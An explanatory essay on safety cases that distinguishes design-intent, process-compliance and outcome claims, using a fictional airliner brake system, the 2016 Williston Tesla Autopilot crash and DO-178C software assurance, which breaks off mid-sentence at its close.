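# Design-intent and process-compliance claims versus outcome claims in safety cases

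## What is a safety case, and what kinds of claim can it make?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, military equipment and driverless trucks, usually because a regulator or customer requires one before the system can operate. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind now mention safety cases in their published safety frameworks.

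Whether a safety case is required depends on the industry and the country. In British defence procurement, safety cases are routine. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) distinguishes the safety case, the whole body of argument and evidence built up over a project's life, from the shorter report that summarises it at each milestone. California's Department of Motor Vehicles finalised new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. A client alert from the law firm Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), explains that a manufacturer must now submit a safety case covering at least fourteen safety areas to get a permit, and that the department will judge its substance. Until then, American manufacturers had only a federal scheme of voluntary self-assessments. These tended to contain high-level description, and the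 federal regulator neither approved nor commented on them. Makers of airliner software mostly show instead that they have met the objectives of DO-178C, guidance that aviation regulators recognise.

### The parts of a safety case

*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), identifies five parts of a well-structured safety case: claims, arguments, evidence, context and assumptions. A safety case for an airliner's brakes can illustrate what each part does.

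The brakes belong to the S18, a fictional aircraft that the engineering society SAE created for a worked example, *AIR6110 Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example*. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, a team from an Italian research institute and Boeing, describe it in detail in *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System*. The S18 carries 300 to 350 passengers on flights that average five hours, and it has eight braked wheels. Normally, a computer called the brake controller reads the pilot's pedals and the speed sensors and sets the hydraulic pressure at each wheel. If that hydraulic circuit loses pressure, a valve switches to a second circuit, which the pedals work mechanically. If the second circuit's pump also fails, a tank of stored pressure can still stop the aircraft.

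The safety consultancy Adelard uses "claim" to mean a statement about the system that a reader can assess as true or false. The top-level claim is the one the whole case exists to establish, for instance that the S18's brakes are acceptably safe for airline service. Narrower claims support it, such as that no single failure disables all eight wheels. These claims rest on evidence such as test results, hazard logs and mathematical proofs. Product evidence comes from examining or running the system, while process evidence concerns how people built it. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) makes the same distinction. Context specifies what the claims cover, such as which version of the aircraft and which runways.

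Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a manual for software that draws safety cases as diagrams, describes an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Rushby (2015) gives an example in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*. Engineers might argue that a component is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them. They are assuming that the component has no other mode of operation. If it has another mode, the argument fails even if all its test results are genuine.

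The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. It is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Rushby observes that standards essentially specify the evidence a developer must produce, and that the main novelty of a safety case is that the developer must also spell out the reasoning. Developers may still omit it. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published outline of a safety case for an AI system in which the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument.

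The Ministry of Defence's definition requires a case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Holloway and Graydon drop those adjectives, arguing that a bad safety case is still a safety case. Their definition is more useful here because it lets a reader ask what a weak case has established.

### Three claims about one set of brakes

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as an airliner touching down at speed with no brakes. A requirement is a written statement of what the system must do, or must not do. One of the S18's safety requirements is that loss of all wheel braking, during landing or an abandoned take-off, shall be "extremely remote". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on certifying aircraft systems, attaches a number to that phrase: an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁷ or less per flight hour. With an average flight of five hours,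 the ceiling for each flight is

5 × 10⁻⁷ = 1 in 2,000,000.

Each flight ends in one landing, so the S18 should lose all its braking in fewer than one landing in two million. Its manufacturer could write any of these sentences in a safety case:

- The brake controller is designed to prevent loss of braking.
- We developed the controller's software to DO-178C Level A.
- With this controller, the aircraft loses all wheel braking less than once in two million landings.

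The sentence about design is a design-intent claim. It concerns what the controller is meant to do, and any engineer with access to the requirements and drawings can check it before the first aircraft flies. Requirements that never addressed loss of braking would refute it. If an S18's brakes failed and it slid off the end of a runway, the manufacturer could still truthfully say that its engineers had designed the system to prevent that.

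"We developed the software to Level A" is a process-compliance claim about what the development team did. Level A is the strictest grade in DO-178C, for software whose malfunction could do the most damage. The S18's controller plausibly belongs there, since it might also slam on all the brakes when the aircraft is going too fast to abandon take-off, an event that SAE's example requires to be "extremely improbable" (10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour). An auditor or a certification authority can check the claim against the project's records. A missing review or a recorded test that nobody ran would refute it. An accident might send investigators back to the records, but it would not refute the claim unless they found a lapse there.

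The sentence with a number in it is an outcome claim, because it is about what happens on runways. Before the aircraft enters service, the claim is a prediction, and specialists can examine it only through the analysis and tests behind it. Afterwards, airlines and accident investigators can count actual losses of braking. A single loss would not disprove the claim, because if the true rate were exactly one in two million landings, the chance of at least one loss in the first two million would be 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. Five losses in those landings would be strong evidence against the claim, since at that rate five or more would occur by chance only about four times in a thousand.

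You can't always tell from a sentence's wording which kind of claim it makes. Under the American rule for airliners, systems "must be designed so that any catastrophic failure condition is extremely improbable". This is worded as design intent, but "extremely improbable" refers to a frequency of failure, which the applicant has to support. Before California permits commercial use of a driverless car, it must be satisfied that the vehicle's operation "does not pose an unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. That is also an outcome claim, but a looser one, because the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", as Covington points out.

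### Worn parts and design mistakes

Brakes can fail because a seal cracks or a pump wears out, at a time nobody can predict. Ron Bell, an engineer at the UK Health and Safety Executive, calls these random hardware failures. He contrasts them with systematic faults, which are mistakes in the specification or design that cause a failure whenever a particular combination of inputs or conditions arises. Replacing a part doesn't fix a systematic fault, because the new part has the same mistake.

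The distinction matters most where engineers rely on duplication. If each of two hydraulic circuits fails in one landing in a thousand, both fail together in one landing in a million, provided the failures are independent. As Bell notes, an error in the software specification can make duplicated channels fail at the same moment, in which case the second channel provides no protection.

SAE's example contains a systematic fault. The third version of the S18's brake layout broke a safety requirement that its operating modes exclude one another, so the fourth version adds an input to a valve and moves the pressure tank. The fault was in the design rather than in a worn part, so every aircraft built to the earlier drawings would have had it. Bozzano and colleagues ran an automated analysis of the layouts and found that a flaw affected more of them than the SAE document reports.

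Software has only systematic faults. A program does not wear out, and every copy is identical. If it fails on some input, the cause is how someone specified or wrote it. (A failing memory chip can corrupt a program, but that is a hardware failure.) The main standards treat software this way. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* lists software faults as systematic under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. Under the car industry's ISO 26262, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), hardware designers have to deal with both random and systematic errors, and software designers only with systematic ones.

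An outcome claim about software states how often real use triggers the mistakes in it. Many experts once thought that a failure rate for software made no sense. A first-person account in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) recalls their objection that software fails deterministically, because of human error, and the answer that the range of possible inputs is so large that failures can be treated as a random process. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) gives a mathematical version, in which inputs arrive at random and occasionally put the program into a state where it fails, and the times between failures usually follow an exponential distribution.

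### The missing step

Suppose the S18's requirements specify that the controller releases the brake on any wheel that has stopped turning while the aircraft is still moving. This is a sensible response to a skid, but suppose nobody considered a runway so wet that all eight wheels stop turning at once. On that runway, the controller releases every brake. The valve does not switch to the second hydraulic circuit, because it does so only when the first circuit lacks pressure, and the first circuit still has plenty.

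If one landing in 100,000 is on such a runway, the aircraft loses its braking twenty times as often as the outcome claim allows. Yet the engineers designed the controller to prevent loss of braking, and they may well have completed every activity that Level A requires. Their reviewers and testers compared the code with the requirement, and the code matches. Rushby explains that the top-level claim in a case about software is generally correctness, meaning that the program meets its requirements, whereas in a case about a whole system it is safety. He adds that faulty requirements are outside the scope of DO-178C.

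A design-intent claim and a process-compliance claim can both be true of a system that fails far too often. An author who proves both and then concludes that the brakes are safe has not argued for that last step, which is the one passengers care about. An outcome claim can also be true when a process-compliance claim is false, since a team that skipped half its reviews might, with luck, produce a controller that never fails.

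Process compliance and design intent can still support a claim about outcomes. The FAA accepts process evidence because engineers may be unable to determine all the states of a complex device, let alone test them, whereas they can test a simple device exhaustively. Applicants may therefore rely on planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and code, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that such work gives confidence that faults are rare, from which one can infer that the probability of failure is low. Compliance is a premise in that inference, and design intent can be one too. For example, the decision to fit a second hydraulic circuit is a reason to multiply the two circuits' small probabilities of failure, once somebody has shown that the circuits share no fault.

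Feakins and colleagues would give the development process a larger role than this. They argue that aerospace systems are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because aircraft don't crash in tests. That seems right as an account of where safety comes from, but a reader can't learn from it how often the S18's brakes will fail. To show that, the safety case needs an argument that links those decisions to a failure rate.

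The UK Ministry of Defence's minimum list for a safety case has nine items, which cover several kinds of evidence. They include compliance with the applicable laws, standards and policies, and the competence of key staff. A separate item requires evidence that the safety requirements are themselves valid, and someone should have caught the wet runway problem when checking this.

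## What does it mean to say a system is designed to prevent harm?

The S18's engineers designed its brake controller to prevent loss of braking, but on a wet enough runway the controller releases every brake. Both statements can be true because "is designed to" describes a purpose, which a system can fail to fulfil.

### Purpose and performance

Philosophers have examined this most closely in biology, where organs have functions although nobody designed them. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives the example of a diseased heart, which may be unable to pump even though pumping is still its function. On Millikan's account, an item gets its function from its history. Roughly, hearts have the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped, which helps explain why there are hearts today. Tools can get their functions from their makers' purposes. If someone invents a device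 to open cans on an entirely new principle, it is a can opener even if it doesn't work.

Millikan distinguishes a thing's function, or purpose, from what it functions as. A rock can function as a paperweight although it has no purpose. The philosopher Robert Cummins based his account on the second sense, in which anything that functions as a pump must be able to pump. A manufacturer who writes that a controller is designed to prevent loss of braking claims only that the controller has that purpose, not that it can achieve it.

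Millikan also recalls that Christopher Robin said of a train brake he had made, "It's a very good brake, but it hasn't worked yet." He can call it a brake because he made it to be one, but he has no evidence that it is a very good one.

Larry Wright tied purpose more closely to results. His 1973 article, *Functions*, "decisively re-oriented" the debate about functions, according to Godfrey-Smith (1993). In Wright's later analysis, an animal does something for the sake of a goal only if the behaviour tends to bring the goal about, and occurs because it tends to. Wright counted behaviour as tending to bring about a goal even if it was only the type of thing that does so. Applied to organs, this would let a diseased heart keep its function, because hearts are the type of thing that pumps.

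If engineers used "designed to" in Wright's sense, readers could infer something about a system's performance from the phrase. Millikan objects that any threshold for how strong the tendency to succeed must be is arbitrary, and that some things usually fail at what they are for. A typical mating display, for example, may attract no mate. This dispute hardly matters for a safety case, because a system can tend to work and still fall far short of the required reliability. Brakes that work on nine landings in ten tend to stop the aircraft, but the S18's brakes are allowed to fail on no more than one landing in two million.

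Paul Sheldon Davies argued that historical accounts of function make malfunction impossible. Sullivan-Bissett (2017) replied in *Malfunction defended* by adjusting the conditions for belonging to a functional kind. Engineers can mostly avoid this dispute because they usually write down what they want a machine to do.

### What would show the claim false

A design-intent claim would be false if the requirements never mentioned the harm or if no feature of the design addressed it. Records could also refute the claim by showing that a feature had a different purpose. Suppose the engineers fitted the S18's pressure tank only to hold the aircraft still when parked. Then they didn't design it to stop a landing aircraft after both hydraulic circuits fail, even if it does this very well. So neither good performance nor an accident settles a design-intent claim. Similarly, training records can settle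 whether a developer trained an AI model to refuse dangerous requests, whatever the model later does.

Without written records, the claim rests on what people remember intending, and an outsider has almost no way to test it.

### From what people need to what happens

Between a purpose and a result there are several places to go wrong. Someone has to work out what people need, write it down correctly and build what the document describes, and then the product has to cope with real conditions. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, divides the job into four claims:

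1. The requirements capture what the customer wants.
2. The engineers' assumptions about the world are accurate.
3. If those assumptions hold, a system that follows the specification will meet the requirements.
4. If they hold, the system as built follows the specification.

Here a requirement describes an effect on the world, such as stopping the aircraft, and a specification describes how the system will achieve it. The third claim in the chain fails on the wet runway because the specification's rule about releasing stopped wheels prevents the system from meeting the requirement to keep the brakes working.

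Rushby points out that preventing harm is seldom the purpose of a system. Customers who ask for a secure banking system want it for banking, and they may leave expectations such as "don't hurt me" unstated. A safety requirement can therefore conflict with the ordinary requirements, as it does in the S18. More often, according to Rushby, problems come from unanticipated behaviour of a component or a neighbouring system.

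The Overarching Properties are an attempt to state everything a product must have before a regulator approves it for use on an aircraft. The FAA began the work with a workshop in December 2015, and a working group that included NASA and industry finished the current version in April 2019. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains the three properties but is not official guidance. The definitions below follow it, and the examples apply them to the S18.

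| Property | Definition | How the S18's controller could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The "defined intended behavior" captures the "desired behavior" accurately and in full | The requirements tell the controller to release every stopped wheel, even when all eight have stopped |
| Correctness | The implementation is "correct with respect to its defined intended behavior" in foreseeable operating conditions | A coding mistake makes the controller release wheels that are still turning |
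| Innocuity | Parts of the implementation that the defined intended behavior does not require have "no unacceptable impact" | Code left over from another aircraft, which the S18 doesn't need, switches off the brakes |

"Desired behavior" covers the needs and constraints of everyone with a legitimate say in the product, including those from regulations and the safety assessment. "Defined intended behavior" is the written record of these needs and constraints, typically a set of requirements. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment.

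On the wet runway, the S18's controller lacks intent but may well have correctness, since the code meets its requirements. Its innocuity is unaffected because the harmful code implements those requirements.

The property of intent is much more demanding than a design-intent claim. The claim "The controller is designed to prevent loss of braking" means that the written record includes this aim. Holloway treats the existence of a record as a precondition for showing intent, correctness or innocuity. For the product to have intent, the record must also be accurate and complete. A design-intent claim alone does not show that the record meets these conditions, or that the product has correctness or innocuity.

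*From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, describes a neural network that monitored the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. Assessors established one of the properties, innocuity, so they had grounds to think the monitor would do no harm. They couldn't fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because of limits in how representative the data were, so they had much weaker grounds to think it would do its job.

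A product with all three properties can still fail in service. "Foreseeable operating conditions" means all known conditions, normal and abnormal, so it excludes any that developers and regulators don't know about. Holloway warns that people have more often underestimated the range of possible conditions than overestimated it. Users of the framework also assume, without having to justify it, that the people consulted know enough to express what they need. None of the properties is a failure rate, so an outcome claim needs further evidence about how often the remaining mistakes and unknown conditions will cause failures.

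### Harm without a fault

Some engineers say that a system has failed only when it departs from its specification. Holloway notes that in the aviation industry, a product has also failed if it doesn't do what people intended, even if the mistake was in the specification. Under the narrower definition, a controller that released every brake on a wet runway would not have failed if it was following its specification.

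In the car industry, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that can arise when nothing has malfunctioned. A separate standard, ISO 26262, deals mainly with hazards that malfunctions cause, such as a sensor losing power. According to Daw and Holloway, ISO 21448 addresses insufficient specifications and limitations in the operating environment, including unintended behaviour by a system that is operating correctly within its design limits. An engineer who applies it has to show more than that the system works as intended, because the intended behaviour may itself be unsafe in some conditions. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a well-known example of this problem in aviation.

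Daw and Holloway match ISO 21448 with innocuity. Part of the standard seems to fit intent better, since an insufficient specification omits something people need.

### "Not designed to": the Williston crash

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a four-lane road near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot controlling its speed and steering. A truck coming the other way turned left across its path, and the car went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof. The driver died. The car's collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not activate.

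The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and found no mechanical failure. Its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), concluded that the car's automation "was not designed to, and did not," identify the crossing truck. Tesla had designed the collision system to recognise slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane.

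Whether a system was designed to do something and whether it does it are separate findings, because a car can respond to things its designers never had in mind. Tesla's cruise control could brake for an object it couldn't classify if the camera and the radar both detected it. Only tests or experience could show how the car would respond to crossing traffic. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track. The Tesla avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither car responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path.

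NHTSA's (2017) inquiry covered 43,781 Teslas whose braking or Autopilot systems "may not function as designed". The agency found no defects and no incidents in which the systems had failed to perform as designed. But none of the companies it contacted had designed the emergency braking in its cars, up to the 2016 model year, to handle crossing traffic. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, similarly said, "In this crash, Tesla's system worked as designed" (quoted by BloombergNEF).

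Tesla could reasonably argue that Autopilot was a driver-assistance system and that the driver was responsible for watching the road. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. Tesla's manual warned that the automatic steering was only for "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". On this view, "not designed to" means that dealing with crossing traffic was the driver's job.

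The NTSB accepted part of this. It gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. But it also found that Autopilot's design contributed to the overreliance by letting the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. The road at Williston had junctions, so it was not limited-access, yet the software would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there. Board member Christopher Hart added that very few owners read the manual, and that the road was arguably a "highway" anyway.

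The investigators call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its operational design domain. They recommended that manufacturers build such systems so that they operate only in those conditions. Their reasoning applies to any safety case that contains the words "not designed to". The phrase identifies a situation the system doesn't cover, and the author then has to show that the situation is rare or that something else deals with it. Crossing traffic is not rare, since intersection crashes made up 36% of all American crashes, according to a study the NTSB cited.

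Tesla's safeguard against inattention measured small forces on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was engaged, and gave warnings if it detected none. During the final trip, Autopilot was active for 37 minutes, and the car detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of that time. It displayed seven visual warnings and sounded a chime after six of them. The NTSB concluded that this was not an effective way to keep a driver engaged, partly because people can touch a steering wheel without looking at the road.

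### Where statements of design intent help

A hazard analysis needs a statement of what the system is meant to do. In a hazard and operability study, a team takes each intended function and asks what would happen if the system did none of it, more of it, less of it or the reverse. "Prevent loss of braking" is too vague for this, but "release the brake on any wheel that has stopped turning while the aircraft is moving" is precise enough. Asking about "more" should then lead the team to consider eight stopped wheels instead of one. The team must also consider the runway, because the controller follows its rule exactly on the wet runway. They also need to look beyond the intended functions because, as Rushby notes, one component can harm another by overheating it or straining its power supply.

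Knowing that a system worked as designed also helps engineers decide what kind of remedy to look for after an accident. Replacing parts would not have prevented another crash like the one in Williston. In September 2016, Tesla instead changed the software on all its cars to warn drivers sooner when they weren't touching the wheel. After three warnings, the automatic steering would switch off for an hour or until the driver restarted the car.

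A claim about design intent can also support an outcome claim when it names a specific barrier. "The S18 has a tank of stored pressure that can stop the aircraft if both hydraulic circuits fail" is much easier to check than "the S18 is designed to stop safely". An inspector can find the tank on the drawings and on the aircraft, but how much it adds to safety depends on how reliably it works.

Suppose both circuits fail together in one landing in a million, as in the earlier example, and the tank works with probability *p* when they do. The aircraft then loses all braking with probability

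(1 − *p*) × 1/1,000,000 per landing.

To meet the ceiling of one in two million, *p* must be at least one half. If tests show that the tank works nine times in ten, the aircraft loses its braking in one landing in ten million. If the tank never works, the rate is still one in a million, twice the ceiling, even though the tank is installed as designed. The tests also have to reproduce the conditions in which both circuits fail. A tank that works nine times in ten on a test bench would not help if whatever disabled the circuits had also drained it.

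## What does compliance with DO-178C show about airborne software?

Complying with DO-178C is the usual way to get regulatory approval for airliner software. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, publishes the standard with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. They issued the first edition in 1982 and rewrote it in 1992 as DO-178B, which introduced the levels in use today. DO-178C followed in December 2011, with few changes to the core text.

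Companies don't have to use DO-178C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as an acceptable way, but not the only way, to comply with the regulations on software. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart, adds that any alternative must ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

### How software gets its level

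How strictly software developers must apply DO-178C depends on the system safety assessment, a separate process in which engineers work out how each aircraft function could fail and how serious the consequences would be. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) changed the airworthiness rules to standardise the criteria for these assessments on airliners.

The assessment assigns the software a level based on the worst failure the software could contribute to. Each level has a set of objectives, which are results the developer must achieve. The counts in this table come from Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*.

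| Level | Worst effect of a malfunction | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition in every decision, showing that each can affect the outcome |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 63 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No set amount |

Loss of all wheel braking on the S18 is a hazardous failure under the FAA's limits and would by itself suggest Level B for the controller's software. The software needs Level A, however, because sudden braking when it is too late to abandon take-off would be catastrophic.

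One typical objective is that the source code complies with the low-level requirements. High-level requirements describe what the software must do, and low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write code directly from them. DO-178C suggests activities for meeting each objective, but a developer can substitute others if the regulator agrees.

The applicant first sends the regulator a plan explaining how it will comply. At the end, it submits a summary of what it did and an index that identifies the exact version of the software. On request, it must show the FAA the rest of its records, including requirements, reviews and test results. Officials can therefore approve software after reading only part of the evidence.

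### What Level A adds to Level B

Level A has two more objectives than Level B. One concerns machine code that the compiler adds without corresponding source code, and the other requires a stricter measure of test coverage. Level A also requires independence for more objectives, meaning that someone other than the author of an item must check it. Level B already requires independence for some objectives, such as confirming that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements.

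Engineers write tests from the requirements and then analyse which parts of the code those tests exercised. Unexercised code may mean that a test is missing, or that the code does something the requirements don't call for. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, stresses that this analysis is not testing. If the existing tests cover the code well enough, the developer doesn't have to write any more.

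Suppose the S18's requirements tell the controller to release a wheel's brake if the wheel has stopped turning and either of two sensors shows that the aircraft is moving. In the code, this is a single decision with three conditions. Here are four possible tests:

| Test | Has the wheel stopped? | Does sensor 1 show movement? | Does sensor 2 show movement? | Should the brake release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
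| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Test 1 alone reaches the instruction that releases the brake, so it achieves statement coverage, the Level C measure. Tests 1 and 2 together produce both outcomes of the decision, so they achieve decision coverage, the Level B measure. But sensor 2 shows no movement in either test. If the programmer had mistakenly reversed its signal, so that the code read "moving" as "stopped" and vice versa, both tests would still pass.

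Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 2 show this for the wheel, tests 1 and 3 for sensor 1, and tests 3 and 4 for sensor 2. With the reversed signal, the controller would release the brake in test 3 and keep it on in test 4, so both tests would fail and expose the mistake.

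Testing every combination would take eight tests for a decision with three conditions and 1,024 for one with ten. MC/DC can take as few as four and eleven, respectively. According to Holloway, the committee behind DO-178B wanted developers to explore the logic of Level A software fully but recognised that this was impractical, so it adopted MC/DC as a compromise, based on experience from three aircraft programmes. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) attribute the reliance on coverage partly to the lack of any objective measure of software quality.

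Even running all eight tests would not reveal the S18's problem on a wet runway, because the answers in the table's last column come from the requirement. A controller that releases every stopped wheel therefore passes.

### Evidence about the software itself

Many of the objectives in DO-178C concern the software itself, so it is too simple to describe it as a standard about process, as people often do. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010), for example, calls DO-178B's approach "highly prescriptive" and says that it centres on compliance with a defined process.

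In a preliminary sorting of DO-178C's objectives in 2013, Holloway classed 21 of the 71 at Level A as bearing directly on whether the software is correct. One of these is that the machine code complies with the high-level requirements. If it doesn't, the software can't be correct. Objectives that bear directly on correctness make up about three in ten at every level from A to D.

Another 36 affect how confident a reader should be that the software is correct. Some concern the developer's process, such as having a system for reporting problems and controlling changes. Others concern the tests, such as their coverage. Software can be correct even if the tests missed a statement, but thorough coverage is a reason for more confidence. The remaining 14 set the context, for example by requiring the regulator's agreement to the plan.

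A company that has complied with DO-178C has a good deal of product evidence. It has run tests based on the requirements and traced the high-level requirements back to the system requirements, which helps reviewers find high-level requirements that lack a source. Habli and colleagues accept that a rigorous process makes outputs such as test results more trustworthy. Their main complaint is that someone still has to explain how those outputs show that a safety function works, and the standards leave this argument out.

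### No failure rate

DO-178C warns that developing software to a software level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate ..." (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). Safety engineers therefore can't use software levels in their calculations the way they use hardware failure rates. DO-178B contained almost the same warning.

The limit for catastrophic failures, on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, is a target that the aircraft has to meet, and a team can achieve all 71 Level A objectives without measuring anything against it. Level A is for software that could contribute to such a failure, and Habli and colleagues write that Level A software "corresponds to" this rate. But if the S18's engineers entered 10⁻⁹ as the failure rate of the controller's software and cited Level A as their evidence, they would be misusing the standard.

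The committee also declined to give guidance on predicting reliability from measurements made during development, such as the rate at which developers find defects. It had too little confidence in the results of the methods then available.

IEC 61508 does attach failure rates to its levels. At its highest level, SIL 4, a system in continuous use should fail dangerously between once in 100 million hours and once in a billion hours. But Habli and colleagues see the same gap for software, because following the SIL 4 process doesn't demonstrate that the software achieves that rate.

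On their account, compliance with either standard supports a claim about confidence, which depends on how much people know, rather than a claim about a failure rate. The S18's engineers could have excellent reasons to believe that few mistakes remain in the controller's code without knowing how often a landing would trigger one of them.

Regulators have differed over whether this confidence is enough for flight controls, where a single mistake could disable every channel at once. In a 2014 draft, the European regulator EASA said that development assurance alone isn't necessarily enough, and that the design should include protection against such mistakes. Daniels and Tudor object that EASA never formally issued the draft, and that it relied on a since-withdrawn position paper whose sources don't appear to support EASA's view. But EASA's concern doesn't depend on those sources, because if DO-178C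 gives the software no failure rate, designers can't use the software's level to calculate that a single program is reliable enough.

### The argument behind the objectives

DO-178C contains little explanation of why meeting its objectives should make software safe. In September 2012, NASA and the FAA began a project called Explicate '78 to write out the missing argument. Holloway and Graydon published the full reconstruction in 2018. They kept as close as possible to the words of the standard and its supporting document, and waited to judge the argument until they had finished reconstructing it. FAA specialists and others commented on drafts.

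At Level D, the least demanding level with any objectives, the conclusion is that the software "performs its intended function at acceptable level of safety". It has two main premises:

1. The high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements allocated to the software.
2. The executable object code, which is the machine code that runs on the aircraft, is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements.

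A refinement is a more detailed version that preserves what the original requires. For the first premise, the developer shows that the high-level requirements comply with and trace back to the system requirements, and that they are accurate and consistent. The second premise rests largely on tests, which must show, among other things, that the code complies with the high-level requirements, handles abnormal conditions and is compatible with the aircraft's computer. If both premises hold, the software is correct with respect to its system requirements.

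Alongside this main argument, Holloway and Graydon set out a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the evidence. At Level D, it covers planning, checks on the verification work, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the regulator. Much of this is backing evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence is trustworthy. For instance, configuration management includes labelling every version of the code. Without those labels, the S18's team might test one version of the controller's software and install another.

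Levels C and B add premises to both arguments. From Level B to Level A, only the confidence argument changes, because the two levels' objectives differ only in matters of confidence. A Level A developer therefore makes the same claim about what the software does as a Level B developer, but with better reasons to believe it. The same program could in principle qualify at either level, depending on how thoroughly people had checked it.

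### From correctness to safety

Neither of the two main premises mentions safety, but the conclusion does. Holloway and Graydon agree that correct software is not necessarily safe. They think the step is justified here because DO-178C assumes that engineers have done other work outside it. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. The requirements include everything the software must do to keep the aircraft adequately safe.
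2. The software meets its requirements.
3. Therefore, the software does everything it must do to keep the aircraft adequately safe.

DO-178C is a guide to establishing the second line. The first line depends on the system safety assessment and on the engineers who allocate requirements to the software. Holloway therefore accepts the common remark that DO-178C is not, strictly speaking, a safety standard.

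Software developers do have to tell the safety team about any derived requirements, which in DO-178C confusingly means new requirements that do not come from a higher-level one. Suppose the S18's programmers decide that the controller should ignore the pedals for two seconds after a restart while it checks its memory. This would be harmless at the gate, but if the controller restarted just after touchdown at 70 metres per second, the aircraft would travel about 140 metres before the pedals worked. The programmers may not have thought of that, so the safety team has to see the requirement.

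A team that follows DO-178C may correctly implement bad system requirements. Holloway and Graydon mention requirements that overlook a known hazardous state or force the system into one. The S18's rule about stopped wheels forces the system into a hazardous state on a wet runway. Unsafe requirements have contributed to real accidents. The safety assessment can also assign the wrong software level. If it assigns Level D to software that could cause a catastrophe, developers are more likely to introduce critical errors and miss them.

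Holloway and Graydon say that adopting DO-178C alone would not serve an industry well if its software developers write their own requirements. They also question whether aviation can keep safety assessment separate from software development as software takes over more functions.

DO-178C lists completeness among the characteristics that a developer's records should have, but none of its objectives specifically requires the developer to show that the high-level or low-level requirements are complete.

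### Reasons that nobody could recover

For many steps in the argument, Holloway and Graydon found no stated reason why the premises were enough. For example, at Level D, the high-level requirements must be compliant, accurate, consistent and traceable. At Level C, they must also be verifiable and conform to the developer's standards, and their algorithms must be accurate. Neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why the shorter list is enough for Level D, or why Level C needs exactly these additions. Holloway and Graydon therefore just assert in their reconstruction that the list is sufficient.

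The rules on test coverage have a similar problem. The supporting document explains where MC/DC came from, but for Level C it says only that statement coverage was "deemed satisfactory".

Holloway and Graydon chose not to guess at the missing reasons. The committee that wrote DO-178C had tried to produce a comprehensive rationale. Its members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but not on the specific reasons for them. They agreed even less about the reasons for assigning objectives to particular levels.

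The objectives may still work well, and software developed under DO-178B has a good service record. But without the reasons behind them, nobody can say how much confidence each objective contributes. Holloway also points out that it is hard to predict whether past success will continue if nobody knows what caused it. This matters most for software unlike any the committee had in mind.

Holloway and Graydon consider the main arguments generally adequate in the abstract, but they think the supporting steps are hard to judge without details of a real project, such as its requirements and its reviewers' findings. They think this difficulty may be a good reason for the FAA's practice of approving software only for specific products.

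### What the manufacturer can claim

Compliance supports a claim about correctness, and a claim about safety only if certain conditions hold. Because the S18's requirements are unsafe on a wet runway, its manufacturer could make the first claim but not the second. For an aircraft without that flaw, the full claim would be:

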